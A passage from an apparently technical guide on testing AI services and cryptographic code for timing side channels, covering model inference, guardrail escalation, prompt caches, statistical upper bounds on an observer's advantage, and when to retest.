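| Guardrail | messages approved at once and messages approved after escalation | number of tokens, cache state, model's answer |
| Whole service | each of the pairs above, sent from outside | output length, load, cache state |

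For the security code, the tester should examine the compiled program that the provider will install, built with the same options, because compiler optimization can affect whether code leaks. Reparaz and colleagues include a small function that runs in variable time without optimization but shows no detectable leak with it. Clang has done the opposite by adding branches. The timing tests should run on the same processor model as in production, with the same firmware and constant-time mode settings. They should cover everything that touches the secret, including loading the key from a file, where Brumley found the timing difference between short and full-length keys. For a key check, the tester can compare guesses that are wrong in the first character with guesses that are wrong only in the last.

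A test of the model starts with a single request on an otherwise idle machine. Both classes of input have the same length, say 500 tokens, and the tester makes the model write exactly 100 tokens, even if it would have stopped sooner. Any remaining timing difference comes from the computation itself, such as an early exit, the routing between experts or the processor's clock speed. The tester next switches on speculative decoding and lets answers end naturally, because an observer on the network would use the length of the answers and the bursts in which tokens arrive. Batching needs a separate step because graphics processors usually work on several requests at once, and a long request from someone else slows all of them. The tester should therefore run both classes alongside the same set of other requests.

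Guardrails are harder to test because verdicts depend on meaning. To find out whether response times reveal an escalation, a tester needs pairs of approved messages, equal in length and similar in subject, where only one triggers a second check. "My brother's pills ran out, how many can he safely miss?" and "My brother's pills ran out, how many would be dangerous?" might form such a pair once the tester has matched their token counts. The tester can use the provider's internal log to confirm whether the second check ran.

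The number of different messages matters more than the number of measurements. Suppose a tester times 20 messages per class 1,000 times each, and processing times vary between messages in a class with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, for reasons unrelated to the verdict. The difference between the class averages then has a standard error of at least 10 × √(2/20) ≈ 3.2 milliseconds, however often the tester repeats each message. With 1,000 messages per class, timed once each, this part of the error falls to 0.45 milliseconds. A t-test that treated the 20,000 measurements per class as independent would almost certainly report a leak, even if the difference came only from the particular messages chosen.

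Prompt caches can distort the results of any of these tests. The simplest precaution is to use a new cache salt for every request. When the cache itself is under test, the tester should empty it before each trial and report the results of first probes separately, since some defences protect only against later probes.

The last stage tests the whole service from outside while it handles a replay of realistic traffic. The tester records everything that a client or network observer could: the time to the first token, every packet's time and size, the total duration, error codes and reported token counts. The test should also run when traffic is light, because heavy traffic hides small timing differences and an attacker can wait for a quiet period. Sun and Xiao's load-visibility test also belongs in this stage.

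Every layer needs two controls. First, the tester randomly splits one class in half and compares the halves. If the test shows a difference, the set-up is at fault, as it was with Kario's identical numbers. Second, the tester adds a known delay to one class, such as 5 milliseconds in a guardrail or 20 cycles in a key check. A test that misses this delay would also miss a real leak of the same size.

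### Reporting an upper bound

A customer can do more with "an observer gains at most 0.05" than with "passed". Let D be the largest measured gap between the two cumulative distributions, the single-threshold advantage that Gu and colleagues used in their caching audit. With n independent measurements per class, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the measured gap can be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the true gap is at most

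D + 2√(ln 80 / 2n) ≈ D + 3/√n.

With 10,000 measurements per class, the tester adds 0.03 to the measured gap. Chance alone produces a gap of about 0.01 at this sample size, so even a service without any leak gets a bound of around 0.04. Since advantages can add up, an observer who sees ten messages from the same patient could have an advantage of up to 0.4. A provider that wants to promise a lower bound needs more measurements, and reducing the added term to 0.001 takes about 9 million per class.

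This is also why code that handles keys needs inspection. The leaky key comparison in the first section gave an advantage of only 0.00004 per measurement. Lowering the bound to that level from outside would take more than 5 billion measurements per class, whereas Timecop can find the responsible branch in one run.

An observer who combines many packet times and sizes can do better than one who uses a single threshold. To estimate that observer's advantage, the tester trains a classifier on half of the data and counts its correct and false detections on the other half. With 10,000 test cases per class, adding 0.017 to the measured advantage gives a 95% upper bound for that classifier. Another classifier might still have a larger advantage, and no finite number of measurements can rule this out without some assumption about the distributions.

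Time slots provide such an assumption. If a service can send its answer at only six possible moments, an observer has just 64 possible sets of moments for which to guess "escalated". With 10,000 independent measurements per class, adding 0.027 to the largest measured difference gives an upper bound that covers all 64 sets, and therefore every possible analysis of one response's timing. Limiting the possible release times thus makes a service both safer and much easier to test.

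A report should give the bound together with the classes, the number of different inputs, the observer's position, the load, and the hardware and software versions. Without these details, a reader can't tell which attackers the bound covers.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. A new compiler can introduce leaks even when the source code is unchanged, as Clang 18 did with BearSSL. Geimer and Maurice compared compiler versions by matching each warning to a line of source code, because addresses in the compiled program change between versions. An operator can do the same before an upgrade and review only the newly flagged lines. New processors, firmware or operating-system settings require new timing tests even when the program is identical.

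Changes to the AI components matter as much. A new model may split text into different tokens and change the packet sizes. A new guardrail threshold changes which messages the service escalates, and a new small model for speculative decoding changes the token bursts. A new scheduler or cache policy can expose one customer's requests to another. A fall in traffic can do the same if queueing delays used to hide the timing differences.

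Some of this testing can run automatically. Inspecting a small cryptographic function takes from under a second to a few minutes, depending on the tool, so developers can do it after every change. They should also keep a test for every leak they have fixed, because old mistakes return, as Brumley notes about the KyberSlash division.

Timing tests take longer than ordinary tests and sometimes raise false alarms. If a provider runs 20 of them every night, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, it will get about 73 false alarms a year, and its engineers will soon ignore them. Repeating a failed test once with fresh data, and alerting someone only if it fails again, reduces this to less than one a year. If a test detects a real leak 95% of the time, this procedure will still catch the leak on the first night about 90% of the time.
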